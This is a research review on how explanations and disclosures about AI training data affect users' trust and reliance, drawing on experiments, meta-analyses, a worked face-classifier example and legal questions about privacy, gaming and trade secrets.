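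A more informative experiment would use two real face models, one trained on the 1,000 confounded photographs and one on a set in which group and emotion are unrelated. Each participant would see either no information about the data, 20 sample photographs, separate totals for group and emotion, or a table of emotion by group. They would then predict the model's answer for a happy person from group B, and decide whether to accept its answers on new faces. If the table worked, people who saw it would override the confounded model's mistakes and still accept correct answers from both models. Separate totals would be the same for both models, so any extra trust they produced would be unwarranted. Anik and Bunt call for studies of behaviour with real systems, but expect it to be hard to find enough systems with documented datasets.

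## What explanations of decisions do to trust and reliance

Researchers have tested how explanations of individual decisions affect people's behaviour far more often than they have tested the effects of describing training data. In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of cases with advice from a model that is sometimes wrong. Only some participants also see the features or reasons behind the advice. If explanations help calibrate trust, the people who see them should follow more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice than those who don't.

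### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the model's advice. Agreement can overstate the model's effect, because a loan officer who follows advice to refuse an applicant might have refused anyway. Campagner and colleagues (2026) therefore developed separate measures of influence and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but how much the AI influenced them and how appropriately they relied on it both varied.

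To observe influence directly, many researchers ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them decide again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that suit this design. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the one the AI advises. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is how far people move towards it:

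weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an officer first estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, the model predicts 40% and the officer settles on 35%, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75.

Neither measure shows whether it was wise to change. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a pair of measures that do. Relative AI reliance is how often people accept right advice after a wrong first decision. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first decision despite wrong advice. Suppose an officer judges 100 loan applications, once without explanations and once with them:

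| First decision | Advice | Applications | Switches without explanations | Switches with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With explanations, the officer switches in 76% of the disagreements, compared with 41% without them. Relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 77%, but relative self-reliance falls from 75% to 25%. The officer makes 78 correct decisions with or without explanations. Accepting all the advice would have produced 80 correct decisions, and switching only when the advice was right would have produced 92.

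A trust questionnaire could easily miss this because it usually asks about the system as a whole, while reliance depends on the particular case, how sure people are of their own answer, and how hard it would be to check.

### Experiments on trust and reliance

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports an early field experiment that measured trust rather than reliance. In an online course, students graded one another's essays and an algorithm then adjusted the grades. According to WARC, a marketing information service, 103 students took part. The experiment compared three levels of transparency. According to the Living Library, an online digest, the medium level included a paragraph about the grading process, and the high level also showed students their raw grades and how the algorithm had adjusted each one.

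Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the paragraph. The fuller account reduced their trust again. Transparency made no difference to students whose grade matched their expectations. Kizilcec concluded that designers who want trust should provide neither too little information nor too much. But this assumes that the students should have trusted the algorithm. Some of those who saw the full calculation may have had good reason to object, for example if the algorithm had lowered a high raw grade. The sample was also small, averaging about 17 students for each combination of transparency level and met or unmet expectations.

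In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) also measured decisions. They asked 33 staff members at an American national laboratory to identify leaves from ten kinds of plant, with advice from a classifier that was right in 20 of every 27 cases. Most people can't name such leaves unaided. The explanations showed similar leaves from the training data, including some from other species that the classifier might have confused with its choice. Participants saw these leaves either as pictures or as rose charts, whose petals represent the classifier's 14 input features. After each decision, they learned whether the advice had been right.

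Explanations of both kinds led people to make more good decisions (following right advice or rejecting wrong advice), with an improvement of 0.84 standard deviations in one comparison. The explanations also made people follow wrong advice less often. The advantage of pictures over charts was larger, at up to 1.90 standard deviations, probably because anyone can see when two pictures of leaves don't match. Participants' ratings did not reliably reflect these effects. They found pictures more helpful in a grid than in a network diagram, but made about equally good decisions with both.

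Seeing a model's formula does not necessarily help people use its predictions well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw the weights. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more when that would have helped them. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

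In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used-car prices shows how this can look like success. People who got only overall advice made good decisions 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for people who got explanations and separate advice based on each type of data about the car. The second group did better because they followed the advice more often. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so accepting all its advice would have beaten both groups' results. Across the whole experiment, people rejected 39% of the wrong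 advice and 28% of the right advice.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. In the 2022 paper's five experiments, people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected over-reliance. In an exploratory part, people over-relied less when explanations were more salient, and not at all once they knew the AI was wrong. Explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes, since anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether a wall blocks it.

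### Averages across many studies

Explanations raise trust on average, but not by much. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The result does not show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

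*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments that measured how often people classified cases correctly. The effect sizes below are differences in average accuracy, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
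| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, advice with explanations would add about 6 points compared with no help, but only about 1 point compared with advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. The 1-point estimate may be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger gains. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect of adding explanations falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

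The effect was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences were not significant. The small average effect is mostly not the result of large benefits in some studies cancelling out large harms in others. After Haag removed five unusual results, the rest varied little more than would be expected by chance, and the average effect was 0.10.

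Haag left out some kinds of experiment that might have favoured explanations. In one kind, the same people worked both with and without explanations, as in the leaf study. In another, people saw explanations only after each task, to help them with the next one.

### Accurate details that mislead

Explanations with no useful content, which researchers call "placebic" or "empty", can persuade people simply by looking informative. The bar-exam experiment by Correll and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious case, in which every detail was true but none helped people judge the model.

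The researchers used records of 20,000 candidates who took the American bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. They built a model that predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting success for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so more of the Black men in the data must have passed than failed.

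Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three displays:

- The basic display had the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- The second display added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The full display also had charts comparing the candidate with others on every feature, and short profiles of the three most similar candidates in the training data.

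The full display contained nothing false, but it could still mislead people. It charted every feature, which suggested that the model used grades and test scores, when it used only race and gender. It also showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which made it harder to see that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

| Measure | Basic display | With accuracy statistics | Full display |
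|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% (both groups together) | | 82.6% |
| Share of errors made by following the model | 75.3% (both groups together) | | 89.3% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 (both groups together) | | 34.2 |
| Rated fairness across race, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People with the full display trusted the model significantly more than people with the basic one, and followed it more often than the other two groups did. The accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise trust. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the basic display mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three people in the experiment partly understood what the model relied on, and nobody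 understood it fully.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the display itself changed people's decisions. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the extra trust was unwarranted, because it came from the amount of detail and not from anything the model did well. But no group saw relevant information, such as feature scores showing that only race and gender mattered, or the model's predictions for each racial group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would have ignored an honest account of how the model worked. Each display also contained everything in the simpler ones, so it is unclear whether the charts, the similar candidates or the amount of information made the difference.

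### Telling lay users about a model's limits

A maker could try to prevent unearned trust by telling people where a model fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 418 people in the United Kingdom with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person assessed the model's predictions for 15 skin lesions and saw its melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score that showed how closely the image resembled the training data.

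All participants first read about the system and its overall accuracy. The researchers then divided them into five groups. One group saw no example predictions. The other four saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, one of each, or one of each with a demonstration of the model's limits. The demonstration showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. For every lesion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a £1.50 bonus.

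Ventura and colleagues judged calibration by comparing these ratings with six measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 cases each person saw. The demonstration of limits had the clearest effect. People who saw it differed significantly from people who saw no examples in three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. A general trust questionnaire showed no such effect after the researchers accounted for differences between people, such as their general tendency to trust AI. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference.

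Which of the five sets of lesions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the model was doing, but part of the effect may be arithmetic. Someone who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70 will seem well calibrated on a set where the model is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it is right half the time. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which don't have this problem.

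Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never learned which predictions were right. They also barely distinguished trust from estimated accuracy, as the two ratings had a correlation of 0.87. Because participants only gave ratings, the experiment did not test whether a warning about the model's limits would affect someone's decision to see a doctor.

### When explanations help

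Explanations seem most useful when they let people check the advice for themselves. The leaf pictures and the mazes let people compare the evidence with the answer. A loan officer often has a harder time checking, because learning that a low income counted against an applicant does not show whether this applicant will default. It helps if the officer has information the model lacks, such as that the applicant has just started a better-paid job. Haag similarly suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation.

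People also need chances to learn when the model is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

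When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty is large enough to include no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Because these figures compare the pair with the person or the AI working alone, they don't show whether explanations made decisions worse than unexplained advice would have. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could also be responsible for the results.

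If explanations need feedback to be useful, they are unlikely to help much in many real systems. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

In the review that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. An explanation cannot help someone improve on a model's advice if they cannot recognise the model's mistakes.

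Some of the best evidence for explanations comes from studies of clinicians, who often have relevant knowledge. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. These counts give small, weak studies as much weight as large, careful ones. In one study, explanations based on similar examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians had both AI advice and heat maps, but much of that gain may have come from the advice.

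*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more direct test, in which researchers varied whether the AI's advice was right. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice than those who did not. The review also found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust in line with the AI's competence. In 3 of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied too much on the AI or used it to confirm what they already believed, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

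These results may not carry over to ordinary work. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026) argues that research on reliance largely fails to reproduce realistic decisions. An online participant loses little by accepting wrong advice about a stranger's exam, while a doctor who accepts wrong advice could harm a patient. The doctor therefore has more reason to check the advice, but may have less time to do it.

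Explanations can also be useful without making decisions more accurate. Haag's analysis did not cover how long decisions took or what people learned over the longer term. An explanation may also help a refused loan applicant point out that the lender used the wrong income. Experiments on following advice don't measure this benefit, because the applicant has no advice to accept or reject.

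## Designing disclosures that users can understand

Experiments on training data and on explanations suggest that true information can inform or mislead people, depending on how a system's maker presents it. Some researchers therefore treat a disclosure as a message to a reader with limited time. A designer who takes this approach starts with what the reader will notice and conclude.

### How cues become trust

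*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) sets out a model of this process called MATCH, short for model, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics. The paper draws on research about websites, where people face more information than they can check. In a survey it cites of 2,500 web users, people mentioned how a site looked more often than any other cue.

MATCH has three parts:

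1. The model has attributes that determine how much people ought to trust it. These are its ability (including whether it works equally well for different groups), the good intentions behind it, and the integrity of the process by which it reaches its answers.
2. The system gives users cues about these attributes. Some cues come from the model's answers, some from information about the model, and some from the way people interact with it, such as a polished design or other users' ratings.
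3. Users turn the cues into a judgement, either by examining them carefully or by applying a heuristic, or rule of thumb.

A loan officer who compares the model's stated error rate with the bank's own records is examining the cue carefully. An officer who assumes the model is sound because a regulator certified it is relying on authority, a rule of thumb that saves time and is often right. Some people use a worse rule and assume that a system is capable because it offers explanations. That would fit the bar-exam study, where accurate but irrelevant details raised trust. Liao and Sundar expect people to fall back on such rules when they lack the knowledge or motivation to look closely, so a cue that informs a doctor can mislead a patient.

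Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the maker uses it truthfully, it reflects one of the model's attributes, and it leads the intended readers to trust that attribute about as much as they should. A maker can check the last condition with Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, which measures whether trust changes with the model's quality. Where that test is impractical, Liao and Sundar suggest that the condition probably holds if readers are able and willing to examine the cue, or if the cue does not prompt them to rely on a poorly supported rule of thumb.

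To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation or certification by an established review board, over cues that are easy to produce, such as a bare accuracy figure. The idea comes from evolutionary theory, in which a signal is reliable if animals without the advertised quality can't produce it. They concede that high costs could shut out small companies. Cost alone also doesn't make a cue reliable, because an attractive chart costs the same to make for a bad model as for a good one. An independent test of error rates is a better signal, since a biased model would fail it however much its maker paid.

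MATCH is a conceptual model, and Liao and Sundar report no experiment. Other researchers have since used it to frame studies of programming assistants (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025)) and of health information (*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025)).

### Checking the claim "trained on diverse data"

Liao and Sundar turn the model into a checklist of four questions. A maker who wanted to advertise the face classifier as "trained on diverse data" could answer them like this:

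1. *Which attribute should users learn about?* Presumably the model's ability, and in particular that it works equally well for groups A and B.
2. *Which cue could communicate it?* The phrase is one option. Others are error rates for each group, the table of emotion by group, or an outside audit.
3. *Is the cue warranted for each kind of reader?* For ordinary users, it is not.
4. *How expensive is it?* The phrase costs nothing, so any maker can use it.

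The third answer needs some explanation. The phrase is truthful and partly relevant, but it would be just as true of 1,000 photographs in which group and emotion were unrelated, so it would raise trust equally in a sound model and the faulty one. It contains no figures for readers to examine, and they are likely to rely on the rule of thumb that Chen and Sundar observed, that diversity means fairness. An auditor might be harmed less, because they can ask for the table.

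Liao and Sundar are more optimistic about a similar cue. They imagine HealthChecker, an app that suggests diagnoses, and judge that a short overview would calibrate patients' trust well. The overview would name the source of the training data, the company's principles and a certificate from its internal review board. They think this would work because rules of thumb about reputation and authority are sound in this case. They did not test the idea, and a certificate from a company's own board is weaker evidence than one from an outsider.

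### What readers can judge without knowing the algorithm

Users can understand much of the useful information about a supervised model without knowing how training works. This includes which features the model uses, how important each one is and which years the data cover. For example, if a loan model's most important feature were the application number, a loan officer with no technical background could see that something had gone wrong.

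Developers can also disclose how well the training went. A developer can split the data into ten parts and train the model ten times, each time holding out a different part for testing. If two models both average 70% accuracy, but one ranges from 50% to 90% and the other from 68% to 72%, the second is more dependable. The developer can also report whether accuracy was still rising as data was added, in which case more data would probably help.

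Information about the output includes the model's past accuracy and its confidence in the present case, which users can easily confuse. A loan model may be right 80% of the time overall but have only 55% confidence in its prediction for one applicant. Users also need to know what a prediction means for their decision. For example, a 20% risk of default might justify a higher interest rate at one bank and a refusal at another.

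None of this would reliably expose the fault in the face classifier, because all ten parts would contain the same confound. A list of important features would help only if it included "group", which it would not for a network that works from raw photographs. The classifier's users also need the table of emotion by group.

### How much to include, and in what order

Designers often assume that ordinary users want a short summary. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested this with 32 people, who assessed AI systems using either summary or detailed descriptions of the training data. The descriptions had the same core content. Some used progressive disclosure, which lets readers open further details when they want them.

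The detailed descriptions took more mental effort, but people preferred them and gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and their own understanding. The effort was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce this effort, although people felt they had learned more.

To measure actual rather than perceived understanding, the researchers asked participants to name each system's strengths and weaknesses and checked the answers for accuracy. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) call this measure limited because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. They warn that detail may make users overconfident, and they observed participants overlooking parts of the long descriptions. They also count it as a risk that summaries sometimes left people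 doubtful, though doubt is appropriate when a system doesn't deserve trust.

People in an experiment have time to read, but other users may be tired or under pressure. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends layers of detail for these users, partly because they often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. Very short notices also have a problem. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reading news articles with notices about AI use. One-line notices demanded more visual attention, while detailed ones did not, perhaps because a single line left readers wondering what the AI had done. Readers said they would prefer to open the details on demand.

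These findings are compatible if a disclosure's first sentence says what the reader most needs to know and the rest follows below. A maker could reasonably put the full datasheet behind a link, but putting a warning there would be a mistake, because users who suspect nothing have no reason to open it.

### Stories, questions and charts

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) gave 39 people information about the training data of an automated hiring system. Some read it as a continuous story, and others chose from a list of questions and answers. The format affected what people emphasised in their criticisms of the system and how accurate those criticisms were.

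According to a web summary of *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, people who read an explanation as a story connected several problems and reasoned about the system as a whole. People who used the question format made narrower, more precise criticisms and felt more in control, but they looked into only what they already suspected. That is a serious weakness when the problem is a confound, because few users would think to ask about one. The summary suggests combining a story with details on demand.

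A maker can also improve the list of questions. *Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from people with little knowledge of AI who were deciding whether to adopt two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors health. They asked about the data and about each system's context, use and specifications. The maker can start with what people want to know and add questions they need answered, such as "Is anything irrelevant linked to the right answer in the training data?"

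Charts can make bias easier or harder to see. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people seven loan decisions, with charts of the features behind each one. About three quarters of the participants were beginners or complete novices in machine learning. In most versions of the experiment the model was biased, and on test data it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. In the first comparison, of six existing kinds of chart, people scored an average of 39.0 on questions about the model when the chart showed how much each feature counted and in which direction, and 23.5 when they had to work this out. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they noticed the bias.

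The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to a chart of the biased model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a chart designed to make the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

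In the second row, trust rose appropriately because the model had improved. In the third, trust rose almost half as much, even though the model was as biased as before. The chart that concealed the bias was accurate, but it was more complex than the comparison chart, with extra graphs that appeared when users pointed at a feature. A developer could therefore obscure a fault by adding accurate information, even unintentionally.

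These effects are small to moderate. The charts concerned single decisions, so the results do not show how people would read a chart of training data. Seeing sex listed as a feature may also have made people suspicious, since some considered even the fairer model discriminatory.

Written figures may draw more attention to unfairness than bar charts do. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had 1,326 people choose repeatedly between two investment models. One earned the same for men and women, and the other earned more on average but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everybody, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women. People chose the fair model more often when the returns were shown as text than as a bar chart. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that numbers make it easy to compare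 men with women, while bars draw the eye to the largest value.

Some people may have knowingly preferred the higher return, so choosing the fair model was not necessarily the better-informed decision. More worryingly, when the researchers labelled one model as biased, people became less likely to choose it, even if it was the fairer of the two. Because a plain warning can influence people this much, somebody needs to check that it is true.

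The format of an explanation seems to matter less for users' mental effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people who worked with an optimisation program reported lower mental demand once they had explanations, whatever the format.

### Putting explanations into words

Many people find charts of feature scores hard to read. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, participants called SHAP charts confusing, and one said they understood text better than plots.

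In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared explanations in words and pictures in an experiment with 280 people, divided into seven groups. One group got no explanations. Three saw the parts of a face picked out by LIME, SHAP or a gradient map. The other three were given facial movements, one group in words (such as "nose wrinkled" or "lips parted"), one as outlines drawn on the face, and one in both forms. After 14 practice examples, everyone guessed which emotion the model would name for each of 28 new faces. The model was wrong about half of these faces.

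People given verbal descriptions of the facial movements, with or without outlines, predicted the model's answers better than people given no explanations. Explanations that used only pictures made no significant difference. All three explanations based on facial movements made people better at predicting that the model would agree with them when it was right and disagree when it was wrong. The groups did not differ in their questionnaire answers about trust and satisfaction.

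This is good evidence that words helped people predict the answers, but it doesn't show that the words described how the model worked. A second network produced the list of movements, and one of its inputs was the emotion model's prediction. The list may therefore have given people a hint about the answer without revealing the reasons for it. For the 1,000-face classifier, a similar description could cover a person's lips and eyebrows accurately without mentioning that the answer depended on the group.

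Companies can now use language models to turn feature scores into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that helps bank analysts find accounts used for money laundering. The analysts found charts of SHAP scores slow to interpret. The new summaries described "a sudden spike in inflows" instead of showing a score beside a technical variable name, and analysts reported forming a first impression of a case faster. The paper gives no evidence that their decisions were more accurate. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay readers rated charts easier to understand when the accompanying text was tailored to them, but tailoring the text made little difference for doctors.

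Ratings like these are weak evidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind were judged only on measures of quality, such as readers' ratings and comprehension surveys, and argues that the summaries give people a reason to trust a model without helping them decide. The language model may also misstate the scores when it turns them into prose. For a fixed fact about the training data, a person can instead write the sentence once and check it.

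### When to show the information

People tend to hold on to first impressions, so what users see before they start using a system can shape their later impressions of it. Liao and Sundar therefore suggest presenting a model's performance when users first encounter the model. The experiment by Ventura and colleagues offers some support, since an introduction that demonstrated a melanoma detector's limits improved some measures of calibration. But users may forget an introduction before they meet a case it applies to.

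A system can also show information only in the cases where it would help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of information for a case *x* as

value(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is the average person's chance of deciding wrongly without the information and *r*₁ is the chance with it. The value is negative if the information confuses people. They prove that the best policy is to show the information where its value is positive, and, if the system can show it only in a limited share of cases, to choose those where the value is highest.

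Suppose that people use the face classifier on a population in which group and emotion are unrelated, and accept all its answers. For smiling people from group B, it answers "sad", which is wrong 85% of the time. If a warning led users to go by the mouth instead, they would be wrong 15% of the time, so the warning would reduce their error rate by 70 percentage points. For smiling people from group A, going by the mouth gives the same answer as the classifier, so a warning would not reduce errors. In practice, the system has to estimate these reductions from people's past decisions with and without the warning.

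In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues let either their program or the participants choose when to reveal advice. Depending on the task, decisions were as good or better when the program chose. The results also suggest that people follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they ask for it. But designers can't rely on requests alone, because people won't ask about a fault they don't suspect.

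A third option is to ask users for their own judgement before revealing the model's answer. Users can then compare the two and may notice a disagreement they would otherwise have missed. This takes extra time and helps only people who can judge the case themselves. Nahulanthran and colleagues asked participants to name the emotion before guessing the model's answer, but they did so in every group, so we can't tell from their results whether the order helped.

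### A notice for the face classifier

The developer of the face classifier could publish this notice, in which every statement is true:

> Our AI recognises emotions with 90% accuracy. We trained it on 1,000 carefully labelled photographs of a diverse set of people, half from group A and half from group B.

A better notice would look like this:

> This program is not a reliable way to tell how someone feels, because its answer depends on which group the person belongs to, whatever their expression. In our training photographs, 450 of the 500 happy people were from group A, and 450 of the 500 sad people were from group B. People in group B are no sadder than anyone else; we happened to take most of the group A pictures from wedding albums and most of the group B pictures from news coverage of disasters. The program learned to answer "happy" for group A and "sad" for group B, which was right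 for 90% of photographs from the same collection but should be right only about half the time elsewhere. If your work requires you to use the program, you should decide what you think before you look at its answer, and neither change your mind because it disagrees nor treat its agreement as confirmation. If somebody has already acted on one of its answers, you can ask our support team for a person to review the decision. This notice describes the program in general and cannot show whether a particular answer is right.

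A developer who knew enough to write this notice should withdraw the classifier and retrain it on better photographs. The notice would still help people who already have a copy of the classifier.

Evidence supports some parts of the notice better than others.

| Part of the notice | Support |
|---|---|
| Warning in the first sentence | Reports that tired users read no further; no direct test |
| Blunt statement of the fault | Gaba and colleagues found that a label changed people's choices, even when it was false |
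| Figures in a sentence | Experiments on text and explicit values by Gaba and colleagues and Kaufman and colleagues, but not on training data |
| Table of emotion by group | Arithmetic shows that it contains the problem; whether ordinary users can read it is untested |
| Full account instead of a summary | Preferred by the 32 people in Anik and Bunt's study, which did not test decisions |
| Deciding before seeing the answer | Reasoning only |
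| Stating the notice's limits and offering a next step | Proposed by Anik and Bunt, untested |

Before publishing the notice, the developer could show it to a few users and ask what the program would output for a smiling person from group B. Anyone who has understood the notice will say "sad".

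## Legal duties to disclose and reasons to withhold

A developer who published an honest notice about the face classifier would probably lose customers. But developers of reliable models also have reasons to keep their data and features private, and some of those reasons are to protect other people. Legislators and courts therefore have to decide what developers must disclose and to whom.

### Privacy of the people in the data

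An explanation that shows training examples can expose personal details directly. A loan applicant shown the three most similar past borrowers, with their incomes and whether they defaulted, might recognise a neighbour. Feature scores can leak information too. Models are often more confident about cases they trained on, which makes the gradients for those cases small. Someone who knows a patient's details could request an explanation for that patient and infer from small gradients that the patient was in the data. If all the data came from people with one disease, this would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

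Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick tested such attacks in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021). Gradient-based explanations leaked information about who was in the training data, and explanations made up of training examples let the researchers recover significant parts of the dataset. Minorities and outliers were more exposed than other people. This is good evidence that explanations can leak private information, but it does not show how often anyone exploits this. A good guess about who was in the data may be enough for blackmail, even though these attacks, like other membership tests, are poor proof in court.

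Small counts in a table of a dataset's composition can identify people even if the table names nobody. If the table shows that all three patients from one village had a disease, anyone who knows that a neighbour was in the data learns that neighbour's diagnosis. To prevent this, statisticians usually merge small groups or add random noise to the counts. But models often work worst for small groups, so merging them may remove the figures that people in those groups would need to recognise the risk.

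### Gaming

When a lender discloses a feature it uses, applicants may change that feature without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, and half have lived at their address for at least two years. Of these, 10% would default, compared with 30% of the others. If the lender announces that it favours long residence, and 200 of the recent movers falsely claim it, the default rate among people who report long residence rises from 10% to 15.7% (110 out of 700). The feature then predicts default less well, and honest applicants may pay higher interest rates as a result.

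Some responses to disclosure are welcome, since an applicant who pays off a debt to raise their credit score also becomes a safer borrower. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight (2020) found field evidence of gaming in Kenya, where they studied how people change their phone use when a known rule rewards it. Models that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change did better than ordinary supervised models. A lender can therefore reduce gaming by choosing features that are hard to fake and checking them, and it can name its features without publishing their exact weights.

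The objection is a weak reason not to describe the training data, because an applicant can't improve their score by learning that the lender's records cover 2007 to 2018.

### Copying and lawsuits

Detailed explanations can help a rival copy a model. If the loan model were linear, with six weights and a constant, a rival could calculate them from the model's scores for seven well-chosen applicants. If the lender also showed the gradients of those scores, the rival could get all six weights from the gradient for a single applicant. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) proved that gradients also make simple neural networks easier to copy. However, a rival with enough access to a model's scores can often copy it without explanations.

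A description of the data usually gives less away. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has argued in court that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replied that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI's argument is even weaker for a bank that trains on its own loan records, because a rival who knows this still doesn't have the records.

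Disclosure may also invite copyright suits. Orr notes that litigation has given AI developers an incentive to be secretive. The risk is greater for image classifiers trained on other people's photographs than for models trained on a company's own records. But for the people whose work developers use, one purpose of disclosure is to make such claims possible. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament, Phelan asks for enough detail for creators to enforce their rights and negotiate payment. The government replied in August 2026 that it had not yet decided whether to require such disclosure.

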